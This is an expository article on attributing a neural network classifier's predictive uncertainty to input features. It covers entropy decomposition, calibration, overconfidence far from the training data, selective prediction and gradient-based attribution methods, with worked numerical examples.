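# How Input Features Shift the Certainty of a Neural Network's Decision

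## What does it mean to explain a model's certainty rather than its choice?

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, and returns a probability for each class in a fixed list. The class with the highest probability is the network's decision. Most research on interpretability, the field that tries to make such models understandable to people, concerns that decision, such as which pixels led to the label "dog" or which blood values led to the label "high risk". A smaller body of research concerns the network's predictive uncertainty, which is how unsure the network is about its output for one input. This research usually produces an uncertainty attribution, a score for how much each input feature contributed to the uncertainty. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu et al., 2026) calls the field explainable uncertainty quantification.

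The use of explaining a network's certainty is easiest to see when the network is unsure. *Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system that assesses whether a patient should receive a treatment. When the system's uncertainty is high, the doctor should not rely on its output, but a list of the features that make the case anomalous would show the doctor what to investigate. In the paper's other example, a data scientist with a model of loan defaults could use the same information to find groups that are under-represented in the training data and collect more records from them.

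### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one number for each class, the logit. Logits can take any value, so the network converts them into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum over all classes:

p_c = exp(s_c) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

With two classes, the softmax probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. If the leading class's logit is larger by s, its probability is 1 / (1 + e^−s). Logits of 0.5 and 0 give probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38, and so do logits of 10.5 and 10, because both pairs differ by 0.5.

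Entropy measures how spread out the resulting probabilities are:

H(p) = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

Entropy is zero when one class has probability 1 and reaches its maximum when all classes are equally probable. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, and two equally probable classes have an entropy of log 2, or 0.693 nats (one bit with base-2 logarithms). A 90/10 split has an entropy of 0.325 nats, and a 99/1 split has 0.056. Entropy doesn't depend on which class is more probable, so 90/10 and 10/90 have the same value. For models that predict a number instead of a class, the common measure is predictive variance, which is the variance of the distribution of values the model predicts for one input.

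### Uncertainty within a network and between networks

A trained network has one setting of its weights and returns one set of probabilities for each input. Other settings might have fitted the training data just as well but given different probabilities for the same input. A Bayesian neural network accounts for this by keeping a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single setting. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) note in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that neural network researchers commonly understand epistemic uncertainty, the part of the uncertainty due to what the model has not learned, as uncertainty about these weights.

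The exact distribution requires an integral over every possible setting, which nobody can compute for a network of useful size, so researchers approximate it with samples. An ensemble does this with several networks, or several random versions of one network, and uses their disagreement as the estimate. Monte Carlo dropout is a variant that takes less computation. It runs one network many times with random units switched off, and each run counts as a member of the ensemble. Chai's Cambridge master's thesis, *Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2018), used 100 such runs for each test image. In 2026, Schiller and colleagues still chose Monte Carlo dropout and a closely related method over separately trained networks to reduce computation.

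To obtain a final prediction from an ensemble of K members, one averages their probabilities. The entropy of that average is the total predictive uncertainty, and it divides into two parts:

H(average of the p_k) = average of the H(p_k) + remainder

The expected entropy is the average of the members' entropies. It measures how uncertain the output is when the weights stay fixed, and represents aleatoric uncertainty, the part due to noise or class overlap in the data. The remainder measures how much the members' predictions differ, and represents epistemic uncertainty. This remainder cannot be negative, since averaging different distributions only flattens them. Chai credits this reading of the formula to *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables* (2017), by Stefan Depeweg and three co-authors.

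A two-member ensemble shows how total uncertainty divides into aleatoric and epistemic parts. If both members output 50/50, the average is also 50/50, and its entropy, the total, is 0.693 nats. Each member's own entropy is also 0.693 nats, so the uncertainty is entirely aleatoric. If one member outputs 100/0 and the other 0/100, the average and the total entropy are the same as before, but each member's own entropy is zero, so the uncertainty is entirely epistemic. Someone who saw only the averaged probabilities could not tell these two cases apart.

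Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty call for different remedies, as Chai showed with artificial data. She trained small networks on three classes of points in a plane and measured the uncertainty at one test point. Stretching one class so that more training points fell near the test point reduced the epistemic part, while narrowing the classes so that they overlapped less reduced the aleatoric part. In each case the other part stayed about the same. But when she added photographs of ships to an image classifier's training set, both parts fell for a test picture of a ship, although more data of the same kind should by definition not change aleatoric uncertainty. She explained that this happened because a network with too few examples had not yet captured the information in the picture. Other researchers have since disputed whether total uncertainty is simply the sum of the two parts.

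The law of total variance similarly divides predictive variance into the variance of the members' mean predictions (epistemic) plus the average variance within members (aleatoric). *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) uses this decomposition.

Studies sometimes use the same name for different quantities. For classifiers, Schiller and colleagues define predictive uncertainty as the variance, across ensemble members, of the probability of the predicted class. Two members that both output 50/50 have a variance of zero, while members at 100/0 and 0/100 have a variance of 0.25. This variance measures disagreement between members but not ambiguity they all share, so an attribution based on it explains something narrower than one based on total entropy, which includes both.

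### Credit for a prediction and credit for its spread

A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its contribution to a model's prediction. This contribution is measured against a baseline, which is a reference input or distribution that represents the feature's absence. In many methods, the scores add up to the difference between the prediction for the actual input and the prediction at the baseline. An uncertainty attribution works the same way, but with an entropy or a variance instead of the prediction.

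It may seem that the two would pick out the same features, on the assumption that whatever matters to the prediction matters to its certainty. Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, constructed a small case in which they share none. Two features, X and Z, each take values between 0 and 1 at random. The outcome Y follows a normal distribution with mean X and variance Z²:

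Y ~ N(X, Z²)

The best prediction of Y is X, so an attribution method applied to that prediction correctly gives X all the credit and Z none. But Z alone determines how widely outcomes spread around the prediction. If X = 0.7, the prediction is 0.7 for any Z. With Z = 0.1, 95% of outcomes lie between about 0.5 and 0.9; with Z = 0.9, they lie between about −1.1 and 2.5. A user who discarded Z because of this attribution would lose the only information about when the prediction is reliable.

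The separation is this clean because Y is a number whose mean and variance can change independently. In a two-class classifier, the entropy is a function of the probability, so a feature that changes the entropy must also change the probability. Even so, the explanation of the entropy differs from the explanation of the probability, as a calculation by hand shows.

### A model with two features

Suppose a model has classes A and B, and its logit, the score for A minus the score for B, is x1 + x2. For the input x1 = 2 and x2 = −1.5, the logit is 0.5. The model predicts class A with a probability of 0.62, and the entropy is 0.663 nats, close to the maximum of 0.693. Zero can be the baseline, since a feature at zero adds nothing to the logit.

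The model chooses class A because x1 contributes 2 towards A, while x2 contributes only 1.5 towards class B. We can explain its uncertainty by removing one feature at a time. Setting x2 to zero leaves a logit of 2, which raises the probability of A to 0.88 and lowers the entropy to 0.365. Setting x1 to zero leaves a logit of −1.5, so B leads with 0.82 and the entropy falls to 0.475. The two features have opposite signs in the explanation of the choice but the same sign in the explanation of the uncertainty, which x2 raises by 0.298 nats and x1 by 0.188. The uncertainty comes from the conflict between them, since either feature alone would have supported a fairly confident decision. Removing x1 also reverses the decision, so a fall in entropy is not evidence that the original class was right.

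The scores for removing each feature separately do not sum to the score for removing both. The separate removals lower the entropy by a total of 0.486, but removing both features at once returns the logit to zero and raises the entropy by 0.030. The scores also depend on the baseline. If x2 were usually near −2, one might use −2 as its baseline. Replacing −1.5 with −2 brings the logit to zero and the entropy to 0.693, so x2 then counts as lowering the uncertainty. Watson and colleagues leave the choice of reference distribution to the practitioner, arguing that different choices suit different purposes.

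Other inputs produce the same 0.62 for different reasons. At x1 = 0.3 and x2 = 0.2, both features weakly favour A, so the uncertainty comes from a lack of evidence. Setting either feature to zero removes some of the little evidence there is and raises the entropy slightly. At x1 = 40 and x2 = −39.5, the logit is again 0.5. If the training data had no values beyond, say, 3 in either direction, this input is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike the data the model was trained on. A single network's probability doesn't reveal this, but an ensemble can. If one member multiplies x1 by 1.1 and another by 0.9, the difference matters little within the training range. At x1 = 40, however, their logits are 4.5 and −3.5, so they predict opposite classes with high confidence.

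| Input (x1, x2) | Entropy of the single model | Entropy with x1 at zero | Entropy with x2 at zero | Epistemic part in the two-member ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, −1.5 (conflicting evidence) | 0.663 | 0.475 | 0.365 | 0.005 |
| 0.3, 0.2 (missing evidence) | 0.663 | 0.688 | 0.682 | below 0.001 |
| 40, −39.5 (unfamiliar input) | 0.663 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.597 |

Neither tool alone separates all of these cases. Removing features distinguishes conflicting evidence from missing evidence, but it lowers the entropy for the unfamiliar input as well as the conflicting one. Splitting uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts identifies the unfamiliar input, but it groups conflicting and missing evidence together because both produce uncertainty within each member of the ensemble.

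An evidential classifier outputs an amount of evidence for each class, and the class probabilities are calculated from these amounts, so it is possible to see how much evidence lies behind a probability. *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification* (2021) illustrates this with pairs of counts for a positive and a negative class. Counts of (1, 99) mean a confident decision. Counts of (50, 50) and (1, 1) both give probabilities of 50/50, but (50, 50) has strong evidence on both sides, which the paper calls dissonance, while (1, 1) has hardly any evidence, which it calls vacuity. Vacuity is a constant divided by the total count, so it is fifty times as large for (1, 1) as for (50, 50). *Multifaceted Uncertainty Estimation for Label-Efficient Deep Learning* formally decomposes the entropy of such a classifier into vacuity and dissonance.

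In this literature, "lack of evidence" covers more than weak features. The text classification paper associates vacuity with out-of-distribution inputs. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), on detecting unfamiliar objects in images, attributes insufficient evidence to sparse training data and notes that an ordinary output of 0.5 could reflect either insufficient evidence or overlapping classes. A classifier may lack evidence because a photograph of a common animal is blurred or because a sharp photograph shows an unknown animal. A better camera would help in the first case, and more training data in the second.

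### Where the question came from

The earliest work used sensitivity analysis, which had been applied to neural networks since at least 1993. This technique takes the derivative of the output with respect to each input feature to estimate how much the output would change if the feature changed slightly. In December 2017, Depeweg and colleagues applied it to the epistemic and aleatoric parts of the uncertainty instead of the output.

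The first experiment used artificial data in which the feature x1 determined the shape of a curve and x2 determined the amount of noise around it. The method correctly assigned the aleatoric uncertainty to x2, and it assigned the epistemic uncertainty to x1. The epistemic result is plausible because the data were generated with few examples at one end of x1's range.

One of the paper's real datasets was used to predict compressor decay in a naval vessel's gas turbine. The temperature and pressure of the air at the inlet had little effect on the prediction but a large effect on the epistemic uncertainty, because each had a single value in the entire dataset. The network had therefore learned no relationship between them and the decay, and any other value would take it beyond its data. An ordinary attribution would list both features as unimportant, but an engineer would want an alarm on them.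 The paper similarly advises monitoring features with high epistemic sensitivity.

Chai studied this question in images in 2018. Neighbouring pixels resemble one another, and a derivative treats each pixel in isolation, so she compared the uncertainty when a patch was known with the uncertainty when it was unknown. She filled the unknown patch with values that were plausible given the surrounding pixels. She used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. In one uncertain picture of a ship, the bow lowered the aleatoric uncertainty, while the grey water around it raised the epistemic uncertainty. Chai suggested that the network had been trained on few ships against grey backgrounds, because most ships in the collection appear against blue. This is a reasonable guess, but she inferred it from the uncertainty map and did not test it by adding pictures of ships on grey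 water. She described her approach as entirely qualitative.

Antorán and colleagues asked the question in the form that later papers adopted: "Which input patterns lead my prediction to be uncertain?" Their method, CLUE, searches for a similar input on which the model is certain. One of CLUE's authors, José Miguel Hernández-Lobato, had also co-written the 2017 paper, and another, Tameem Adel, had supervised Chai's thesis. Even so, the CLUE paper names the 2017 sensitivity analysis as the only existing method they knew of.

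In 2023, Watson and colleagues wrote that very little work existed on explaining predictive uncertainty. By March 2026, Schiller and colleagues had more methods to review, including ones that use gradients, Shapley values (a way of sharing credit among features), the covariance of explanations across an ensemble, or an added output that predicts the variance. Most of them adapt attribution methods that researchers first built to explain predictions, and studies differ in how they test whether the methods work.

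## Does a confident output mean that the decision can be trusted?

An uncertainty attribution divides the model's own uncertainty estimate among the input features. If a network assigns 99% confidence to decisions that are right only 70% of the time, an attribution can correctly explain why the entropy is low, even though the entropy should be higher. Anyone explaining an uncertainty estimate should therefore first check it against the model's errors.

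### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy. A single prediction is either right or wrong, so researchers check calibration on groups of predictions. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the predictions on a test set into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

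ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence and 80 are correct. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 10 percentage points, and if there are no other predictions, so is the expected calibration error (ECE). If the classifier also makes 300 predictions at 60% confidence and 180 are correct, their gap is zero and the ECE falls to 2.5 points, although the predictions at 90% confidence are still correct only 80% of the time. Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel within a bin. If a model classifies 50 cats and 50 dogs, all at 80% confidence, and is right about all 50 cats and 30 of the dogs, its ECE is zero.

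Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the more accurate networks of the time were often badly calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a five-layer network of an older design had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.85%, while a 110-layer network had 16.53%. Greater depth, greater width and weaker regularisation were all associated with worse calibration, though the researchers don't claim to have shown causes. Their explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the loss by making the predictions more confident.

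The paper's remedy is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant T, chosen on held-out data. In the two-class case, 90% confidence corresponds to a logit of 2.20. Dividing it by a T of 1.58 gives 1.39, or 80% confidence. The leading class stays the same, so accuracy does not change. For the 110-layer network, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%.

Those measurements are nine years old. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) still describes modern networks as often poorly calibrated, but it cites Guo and colleagues for this. Its own experiments use the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −log p for the correct class and heavily penalises confident errors. Temperature scaling improved this score for ensembles of language models that had extra training to classify texts, so their calibration could be improved. The models had between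 17 million and 770 million parameters, which is small for 2026, so the result doesn't show how well calibrated the largest current systems are.

Recalibration also changes the explanation. In the earlier two-feature model, with x1 = 2 and x2 = −1.5, x2 raised the entropy by 0.298 nats and x1 by 0.188. If the right temperature is T = 2, these scores fall to 0.103 and 0.058. The decision stays the same, but about two-thirds of each original score came from overconfidence in the logits. Recalibration can change the order of the features when there are three or more classes, but not when there are two, because two-class entropy always falls as the logit moves away from zero.

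### Confidence far from the training data

Calibration is an average over inputs like those in the test set, so a well-calibrated network may still be confidently wrong about other inputs. There is a mathematical reason to expect this from a common type of network, built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, each logit is a weighted sum of the input features plus a constant. There are only finitely many patterns. If we multiply an input by a growing factor α, the pattern eventually stops changing, after which the difference between two logits grows linearly with α. The softmax function turns this growing difference into a probability that approaches 1.

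For example, if the difference is 0.5α, the confidence is 62% at α = 1, 92% at α = 5 and 99.995% at α = 20, even though the input has only moved farther from the training data. Temperature scaling only delays this. With T = 2, the network reaches 99.995% at α = 40. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the confidence approaches 1 in almost every direction, under a mild condition on the weights.

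They also scaled images of random noise until ordinary networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Pixel values have a maximum, so most of the scaled images were not valid, and the theorem does not directly apply to images. But the networks were overconfident on valid images too. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 95% on its own test images, 80% on photographs of house numbers and 83% on noise. Additional training to give all classes equal probability on noise images reduced the average confidence to 26% on house numbers and 10% on noise, but it stayed at 76% on photographs from CIFAR-100.

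When the entropy is wrongly close to zero, an attribution method has little uncertainty to attribute to the features. In the two-feature model, the input x1 = 40 and x2 = −20 has a logit of 20. The entropy is practically zero and stays there if we remove either feature. Both features therefore score about zero, as they might for an easy, familiar input.

An ensemble only partly corrects this overconfidence. The earlier ensemble, whose members multiply x1 by 1.1 and 0.9, detected the unfamiliar input (40, −39.5) because its members chose opposite classes. At (40, −20), their logits are 24 and 16, so both choose class A with near certainty, and the ensemble is as overconfident as the single model. By the theorem, each ReLU member's probability for some class approaches 1 far from the data, so the averaged probabilities approach the fraction of members choosing each class. If five members split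 three to two, the entropy is 0.673 nats, but if they agree it is zero. Disagreement also depends on training. As Heiss and colleagues point out, training each member on a different resample of the data increases it, and settings such as weight decay and learning rate affect it too. Practitioners usually choose these settings for other reasons, so we have no reason to expect them to produce the right amount of disagreement.

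### When to abstain

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its uncertainty is below a threshold and otherwise abstains, so that a person or another system can handle the input. Coverage is the share of inputs the model answers, and risk is its error rate on those inputs. The risk–coverage curve shows the risk at each level of coverage. If the uncertainty estimate is informative, the risk falls as the model answers fewer inputs.

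Good calibration does not guarantee a good curve. For example, two classifiers might each be right on 80 of 100 inputs. One reports 80% confidence every time. The other reports 99% when it is right and 90% when it is wrong. The first is calibrated and the second is overconfident, but only the second's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

| Classifier | ECE | Risk at full coverage | Risk at 80% coverage | Risk at 50% coverage |
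|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 80% confident | 0 points | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 99% when right, 90% when wrong | 18.8 points | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The overconfident classifier can avoid every error by abstaining, while the perfectly calibrated one can only abstain at random, because selective prediction depends on the order of the confidence values and calibration concerns their size. Temperature scaling cannot change this order when there are two classes. Heiss and colleagues also found that temperature scaling an ensemble's averaged output did not change the error rate averaged over all rejection rates.

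Whether ranking or calibration matters more depends on how one sets the confidence threshold. A clinic that wants to refer the most doubtful fifth of its cases to a specialist only needs the model to rank cases correctly by confidence. If the clinic considers a wrong answer ten times as bad as a referral, the model should answer only when the probability of error is below 10%, which requires calibrated probabilities.

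Nodet and George (2026), in *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*, measured how well uncertainty separates right from wrong predictions on CIFAR-10. They used the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen error has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct prediction, so 0.5 is chance. Ensembles of ten networks reached 0.88 with a convolutional design and 0.80 with a vision transformer. They therefore misranked about one pair in eight and one pair in five, respectively, on test images of the same kind as the training images. Abstaining when uncertainty is high is even less useful against confident errors far from the training data. Hein and colleagues note that it does not catch these errors, because the model's reported uncertainty is low.

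### The dispute over aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The total uncertainty may be enough to decide whether to abstain, but a developer who wants to reduce it needs to know what kind it is. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes the split of entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts as standard in several applications, including active learning, where a model helps choose which examples people should label next. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) accept the mathematics of the split but argue that its two terms are poor measures of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

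Wimmer and colleagues' main example is an event with an unknown probability. One learner has seen no data and considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible. A second has learned that the event is either certain or impossible, but not which. Both have a total uncertainty of one bit. For the first learner, the formula gives 0.72 bits of aleatoric and 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. For the second, all of the uncertainty is epistemic. The learner who knows less therefore has the lower epistemic uncertainty. They conclude that the epistemic term measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance.

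The 0.72 bits are also a problem because a learner with no data has no grounds for attributing its uncertainty to noise. The aleatoric term is only the learner's current estimate of the noise, which depends on what it has yet to learn. Wimmer and colleagues also question whether the parts should add up to the total at all. Before any learning, both total and epistemic uncertainty ought to be at their maximum. If they share a scale, the aleatoric part must then be zero, however noisy the data are.

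Their experiments support part of this. When they increased the training set from 1% to 100% of the available examples, the estimated aleatoric uncertainty started high and fell in three of four cases, as it had for Chai's pictures of ships, even though the noise in the data had not changed. They also gave unfamiliar polygons to classifiers trained on rectangles. An ensemble assigned the additional uncertainty to both the aleatoric and epistemic parts, while a method that approximates a distribution over the weights of a single network assigned almost all of it to the epistemic part. The kind of uncertainty estimated therefore depended on the method as well as the input.

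*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose et al., 2026) describes a further limit, which comes from the size of the ensemble. Suppose two members classify an input into two classes, and their average is 95/5. The total entropy is 0.199 nats, of which at most 0.036, or 18%, can be epistemic. This maximum occurs when one member gives 100/0 and the other 90/10. With ten members, nine can give 100/0 and one 50/50, which raises the epistemic share to 65%. In a small ensemble, the uncertainty of a confident prediction will therefore be counted as mostly aleatoric, whatever its actual cause. In the paper's experiments, the epistemic share also shrank as the networks grew, to about 20% for the largest. The aleatoric part was often better than the epistemic part at detecting classes missing from the training data, even though the epistemic part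 is the one meant to detect them.

One reply to these objections is to state when the split can be trusted. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) proves that, under a stronger form of calibration, the aleatoric estimate equals the true aleatoric uncertainty averaged over a group of inputs. This stronger calibration concerns the whole spread of the model's predictions, so an ordinary calibration test on the averaged probabilities does not establish it.

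Another reply is to change the measure. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) treats each class separately. In its variance version, the epistemic part is the variance of the class's probability p across members, and the aleatoric part is the average of p(1 − p). *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts this version, arguing that it avoids the faults of the entropy split. It does avoid one. If a learner's range of plausible probabilities shifts from 0.3–0.7 to 0.45–0.85, the entropy-based epistemic term doubles from 0.04 to 0.08 bits, while the variance stays the same. But the objection about ignorance remains, because the learner with no data has a variance of only 0.083, while the learner who has narrowed the probability to 0 or 1 has a variance of 0.25.

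### Calibrating the two kinds separately

Heiss and colleagues keep the distinction but calibrate the amount of each kind of uncertainty. Temperature scaling has a single constant, so it can only raise or lower the uncertainty everywhere. If an ensemble is too uncertain near its training data and too confident far away, any change of temperature makes one of the two errors worse. Their method, JUCAL, has two constants. It divides every member's logits by c1, which mainly adjusts the aleatoric part. It then multiplies each member's distance from the average logit by c2, which adjusts the disagreement between members, before converting the logits to probabilities and averaging them. It chooses the pair of constants with the lowest negative log-likelihood on held-out data.

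Two members with logits of 3 and 1 give class A probabilities of 0.95 and 0.73, which average 0.84. If c1 = 1 and c2 = 3, the logits become 5 and −1, and the average falls to 0.63. If both logits were 2 instead, c2 would have no effect and the average would stay at 0.88. JUCAL can thus reduce confidence where the members disagree without reducing it where they agree.

Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on six text classification tasks, each with the full training data and with 10% of it. For ensembles of 50 models, JUCAL gave a lower negative log-likelihood than temperature scaling in all twelve cases. On most datasets, five models with JUCAL did better than 50 with temperature scaling, using about a tenth of the computation per prediction. JUCAL also improved the ranking of uncertain inputs. The epistemic estimate of the 50-model ensembles was lower with the full data than with 10% of it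 on all six tasks, while the aleatoric estimate showed no consistent decrease. These results fit the definitions of the two uncertainties better than those of Wimmer and colleagues.

The authors call the paper preliminary, and they used rather large calibration sets. The method also depends on how much the members already disagree. For the input (40, −20), the two members' logits were 24 and 16. Tripling their distance from the average gives 32 and 8, so both members still give class A a probability of almost 1. Held-out data of the familiar kind would not show that c2 needed to be larger.

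### Scarce data or noisy labels

Even a correct estimate of epistemic uncertainty does not show why the model has not learned enough. It may have had few training examples near the input, or many with unreliable labels. Nodet and George propose two estimators to tell these cases apart. Both estimate how much a prediction would vary if the network had been trained on a different sample of data. The estimators approximate the trained network as linear in small changes to its weights, so they need only one network.

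The estimator Ho assumes the same amount of noise everywhere. It multiplies an overall noise level by a term that grows when the test input is unlike the training examples. HeC3 adds up the squares of how far the prediction would shift if each training example were left out in turn. Examples that the network fits badly count for more, so HeC3 rises where labels are noisy. If HeC3 is high relative to Ho, the uncertainty probably comes from noise, and if both are high, it probably comes from scarce data.

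Nodet and George tested this on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures. They merged the original classes into two, then removed one original class from the training data and assigned random labels to another. In one run, bags were missing and trousers had random labels. The ratio of HeC3 to Ho identified test images from the randomly labelled class with an AUROC of 0.97 on MNIST and 0.99 on Fashion-MNIST. Images from the missing class were harder to identify, with best AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.69.

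They also checked whether the estimates predict which remedy works. After they cleaned the labels and continued training, the ratio identified the test images whose predictions changed from wrong to right with AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.94. When they added the missing class instead, the best scores were 0.81 and 0.70. The estimators are therefore a better guide to when to clean labels than to when to collect data. The derivation assumes regression with squared error, and they leave a version for classification to future work. In one artificial example, Ho was also far too low where samples were rare, so scarcity can sometimes cause a high ratio too.

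### Which remedy for which uncertainty

| Source of the uncertainty | Remedy for the model | Response to the case at hand |
|---|---|---|
| Few training examples of this kind | Collect more of them | Abstain, or use a more capable model |
| Unreliable labels in the training data | Correct the labels | Abstain |
| Classes that overlap on the available features | Add more informative features | Obtain the missing information, or abstain |
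| A degraded input, such as a blurred photograph | Improve the measurement | Measure again, or abstain |

Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a given set of features. More examples of the same kind do not reduce it, but a new feature can. Heiss and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts from price and floor area whether a house will sell within a month. Many houses with the same price and area have different outcomes, and more sales records would not change that. Adding the location would explain much of the difference.

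*Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (Kumar, Poggi and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of matching while a model is running. The system tracks objects in video and can switch between a small and a large network. It switches to the large network when epistemic uncertainty is high and aleatoric uncertainty is low. When the image is poor, it stays with the small network, since more computation cannot recover detail the camera did not capture. When both kinds of uncertainty are high, it acts conservatively. The system used about 60% less computation with a negligible loss of accuracy, and it saved more computation than a version that used only total uncertainty.

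The savings are better evidence for the scheme than the near-zero correlation between its two uncertainty scores, because the authors chose the weights in the epistemic score partly to reduce that correlation. Their aleatoric score is also a distance from typical training features, and other researchers use such distances to detect unfamiliar inputs. The scores may be useful for choosing a network even if they don't correspond exactly to the two kinds of uncertainty.

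A larger network is an option only if it has learned more about such cases. When a model's prediction for a patient is uncertain, the doctor can order another test, which may help if the available measurements fit two diagnoses. But if the model was trained on hardly any similar patients, it may not have learned what the new result means for them either, and the doctor should decide without the model.

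## Which features would change the certainty if they moved slightly?

The earliest method, sensitivity analysis, uses the derivative of the uncertainty with respect to each feature. Together, these derivatives form the gradient, which standard software computes in one backward pass through the network. This takes little computation, even for large images. But a derivative describes only the effect of a small change at a single point, and most of the methods below try to overcome that limit.

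### Average sensitivity over a dataset

The sensitivity analysis of Depeweg and colleagues takes the derivative at each of N test inputs, drops its sign and averages the results:

S_i = (1/N) Σ_n |∂U(x_n) / ∂x_i|

Here U is either the epistemic or the aleatoric uncertainty, expressed as a standard deviation so that it has the same unit as the prediction. To estimate U for one input, the researchers drew 200 settings of the network's weights and, for each setting, 200 values of a random extra input that represents unobserved influences. They used the law of total variance to split the variance of the resulting 40,000 outputs into epistemic and aleatoric parts.

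In data from a power plant with gas and steam turbines, temperature and ambient pressure had the highest aleatoric sensitivity for the plant's hourly energy output. The researchers think this is because both affect a complex combustion process, about which the recorded features give only limited information. They recommend looking for additional measurements that depend on a high-sensitivity feature and might explain the noise, but they did not test this recommendation on the power plant.

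The score describes a whole dataset, so it cannot explain a single decision. Without the sign, it also doesn't show whether increasing a feature raises or lowers the uncertainty. Even for a single input, a derivative can be misleading, because it measures how quickly the uncertainty changes with a feature, not how much of the uncertainty that feature is responsible for. In the paper's artificial data, the standard deviation of the noise is 3|cos(x2/2)|. The noise is greatest at x2 = 0, but the derivative there is zero because the curve is flat at its peak. Near x2 = 3.14, the noise almost disappears, but the derivative is largest in magnitude.

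### The gradient of the entropy

Entropy has the same problem. In a two-class model, let z be the difference between the two logits and p the probability of class A. By the chain rule, the derivative of the entropy is a product of three factors:

dH/dx_i = (dH/dp) · (dp/dz) · (dz/dx_i)

The first factor is log((1 − p)/p), which equals −z. The second is p(1 − p). In a linear model, the third is the feature's weight w_i, so

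dH/dx_i = −z · p(1 − p) · w_i

When z = 0, both classes have a probability of 50% and the derivative is zero for every feature, so the plain gradient can't distinguish between features when the model is most uncertain. The gradient also approaches zero as the model becomes certain, because p(1 − p) does. It is largest in magnitude at a logit of about 1.54, which corresponds to 82% confidence.

The last two factors in the formula multiply to give the derivative of the probability, so the entropy gradient is the probability gradient multiplied by −z. This is true of any two-class network, linear or not. Since −z is the same for all features of one input, a map of the entropy gradient shows the same features in the same proportions as a map of the probability gradient. The two maps can differ if there are three or more classes, or if one map covers only the epistemic or aleatoric part of an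 ensemble's uncertainty.

In the running example, the input is x1 = 2 and x2 = −1.5, both weights are 1 and the logit is 0.5. The derivative of the entropy with respect to each feature is −0.118, so a small increase in either feature would lower the entropy by the same amount. A common refinement, gradient × input, multiplies each derivative by the feature's value. This gives −0.235 for x1 and +0.176 for x2, which suggests that x1 lowers the uncertainty and x2 raises it.

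Removing the features one at a time suggested instead that both raise the entropy. The two methods disagree about x1 because they move it by different amounts. The gradient reflects only a small change, and a small decrease in x1 brings the logit closer to zero and raises the entropy. Removal sets x1 to zero, which takes the logit past zero to −1.5, where the model is fairly confident in class B.

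### Adding up gradients along a path

Integrated gradients, a method that researchers introduced in 2017 to explain predictions, takes derivatives all along the straight line from a baseline b to the input x. Applied to entropy, the score of feature i is

IG_i = (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂H(b + α(x − b))/∂x_i dα

The scores add up exactly to H(x) − H(b), a property called completeness. In the running example with a baseline of zero, they are −0.121 for x1 and +0.091 for x2. They sum to −0.030 because the entropy is 0.693 nats at the baseline and 0.663 at the input. The scores thus explain why the model is slightly less uncertain than it would be with no evidence, but not why it is uncertain at all, which a user would want to know. For the input (2, −2), the logit is zero along the whole line from the baseline to the input, so both scores are zero, even though removing either feature would lower the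 entropy from 0.693 to 0.365.

The usual baseline for images is a blank picture. It suits explanations of a class because it presumably belongs to none, but for the same reason a sensible classifier should be highly uncertain about it. Suppose a digit classifier gives a handwritten figure a 60% probability of being a 4 and a 40% probability of being a 9, which is an entropy of 0.673 nats. If the classifier assigns equal probability to all ten digits for a blank image, the baseline's entropy is 2.303 nats, and the pixel scores add up to the difference, −1.630. On balance, the scores then explain why the classifier is more certain about the figure than about the blank image, although the user asked why it is uncertain about the figure. A real network may instead be confident about a blank image, as Hein and colleagues found for noise, and the total then depends on that arbitrary error.

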